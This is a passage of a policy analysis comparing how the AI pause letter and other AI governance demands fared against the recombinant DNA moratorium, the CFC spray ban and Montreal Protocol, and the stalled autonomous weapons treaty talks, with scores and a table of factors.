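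The May 2025 score depends heavily on how much credit is given to laws not yet in force. Full credit would make it equal to the December 2026 score. With no credit, licensing and liability would score zero, while auditing, tracking and provenance would keep 1 point each because of companies' voluntary tests, reports and watermarks.

Biden's order would add only 1 point to the main total, because the EU already earns 1 for tracking, but it would raise the count by attribution from 5 to 7. In his March 2024 review, Aguirre applauded the order, which was revoked ten months later, along with the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act.

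Leaving out the EU lowers the December total by only 3 points, but it removes most binding rules. The score falls from 10 to 6 if only binding or funded results are counted. Two of those 6 points come from China, which published rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025 and began applying them that September.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists kept

Biologists asked for a pause in 1974 and got one. They had just learned to cut DNA and join pieces from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a harmless bacterium with new genes might cause disease.

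Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the worry to a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg wanted to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had put spliced genes for antibiotic resistance into the same bacterium. Berg then gathered a small group at MIT, which published an open letter in July 1974 with four requests:

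- defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or join the DNA of animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself
- think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA
- set up an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to assess the hazards and write guidelines
- hold an international conference early in 1975

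Boyer and Cohen also signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. So the people who led the experiments were asking for a halt, whereas almost nobody from the leading AI companies signed the pause letter.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed the wording "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over" at the meeting. An overwhelming majority agreed, and four or five people voted against the conference's provisional statement. The next day, the new NIH committee adopted that statement as interim rules for federally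 funded laboratories.

The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Three of the four requests were specific enough to score, and each qualified for a score of 2 within two years. The moratorium meets the six-month standard set for an AI pause, although no inspectors checked compliance. Congress passed no law, but scientists had a strong reason to follow the guidelines because the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw the money.

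The feared diseases never appeared. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the conference's organisers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had since done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By then most of the work was unregulated. This warning had the fastest results even though the worst outcomes scientists feared did not happen, so a high score is not evidence that a danger was real.

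### Ozone: a ban after four years and a treaty after thirteen

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a fierce response from industry. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Some sceptics later claimed that chemical companies had invented the problem to sell substitutes as their patents ran out. Critics of the AI warnings made a similar charge half a century later.

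By June 1976 Oregon and two American cities had taken action against CFC sprays, and a few companies had switched to other propellants. That scores 1 point after two years. The federal government acted only after the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory in September 1976. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out the next month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and issued the final order with the Consumer Product Safety Commission in March 1978.

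The ban earns 2 points, but much of the change came before it took effect. CFC emissions from American sprays fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

A treaty took much longer. In March 1985 governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998, as EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) records. Later amendments tightened the limits and added other chemicals. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

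### Autonomous weapons: eleven years without a treaty

The Future of Life Institute published an earlier warning about AI, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), eight years before the pause letter. It concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It has 34,378 signatures, more than the pause letter. An early count by the institute (2015) included 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics. Hassabis also signed it.

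The letter scores 0 after both two years and eleven. Governments have discussed such weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. By September 2026, 76 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them belong to the convention, about 55% of its members. An expert group adopted a report that month, but only after Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. The final version omits ethical considerations and any mention of whether a weapon is predictable or reliable.

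In November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the conference from a treaty campaigner's point of view. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the text.

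### Why the results differed

| | Recombinant DNA | CFC sprays in the United States | Autonomous weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A small research field whose leaders signed the letter | Three federal agencies | 128 countries, each with a veto | Rival companies, or the governments that could restrain them |
| Cost of stopping | Seven months' delay to some experiments | Up to $267 million a year for industry | Possible military disadvantage | Potentially billions of dollars in revenue |
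| Evidence of harm | None | A theory that a national scientific review confirmed | Reports of use in war | Mainly forecasts in 2023, then break-ins by AI agents in 2026 |
| Substitutes | Other experiments and weakened bacteria | Cheaper propellants and pumps | Weapons under human control | None that matches a more capable model |
| Who could enforce | The NIH, through its grants | The same three agencies | Nobody without the major powers' consent | The EU in its own market, but no federal regulator in the United States |

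The ozone case offers the best evidence on cost and substitutes because CFCs had several uses. Sprays caused about 60% of American CFC emissions, according to a May 1977 announcement by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less, so customers stood to gain from a ban. Refrigerators and air conditioners were among the main sources of the remaining emissions. Their manufacturers had no equally easy replacement, and for another decade they denied the science and insisted that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable. The scientific evidence was the same for both uses, so the price and availability of substitutes probably explain much of the difference in response.

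Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives made political action easier long before the treaty. But it took a ban to get spray makers to use them. After the American ban, European spray makers denied that any alternatives were available, even though European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

The AI requests show a similar pattern. The pause, which would have cost developers the most, scored 0. Public research, which costs them almost nothing, and watermarks, which cost much less than delaying a model, both scored 2. Developers can add tests and safeguards to a new model, but nobody can offer them a safer, cheaper product that does the same work.

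Visible harm only partly explains which warnings led to action. Biologists stopped their experiments before anyone was hurt, and the United States banned CFC sprays seven years before scientists announced the ozone hole over Antarctica. Reports of autonomous weapons in war have not led to a treaty. The ozone hole does seem to have helped the Montreal negotiations, since governments accepted limits in 1987 that they had left out of their 1985 agreement. Governments could also measure CFCs by the kilogram, whereas training compute has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

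The number of governments that must agree matters mainly when each has a veto. Under the weapons convention, support from 55% of members was not enough even to open negotiations. The EU can pass most laws without unanimity, so France, Germany and Italy could not block the AI Act on their own. If the Act had required consensus, its binding rules for models might well have become a voluntary code.

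It also helps if an agency already has the necessary power. The NIH could use its control over grants. The EPA relied on the recently passed Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave it broad authority over sprays. Biden's officials had only the Defense Production Act, which gave them no clear power to restrict a model. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly. No AI agreement has a similar provision.

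### Limits of the comparison

These three warnings are all famous, two of them partly because they succeeded. Other cases would change the comparison. For example, the Future of Life Institute recalled in its newsletter of 31 March 2023 that physicists working on the atomic bomb had urged the United States in June and July 1945 not to use it to force Japan's surrender. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August. With only three cases and five possible explanations, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

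The biologists' request was also narrower. Berg's group asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment, while the pause letter asked an industry to stop its most valuable work and governments to build a system of regulation. Narrow requests are easier to grant in full, so the biologists' score of 6 out of 6 is not directly comparable with the AI warnings' 12 out of 20.

The two-year window undercounts slow successes. For the ozone warning, it would have ended in June 1976, before the Academy's report and the first federal proposal. An observer might have concluded then that the chemists had achieved only a few local bans and some bad publicity for hairspray. By December 2026, the pause letter was about as old as the ozone warning had been in March 1978, when American officials ordered the end of most CFC sprays, nine and a half years before the treaty.
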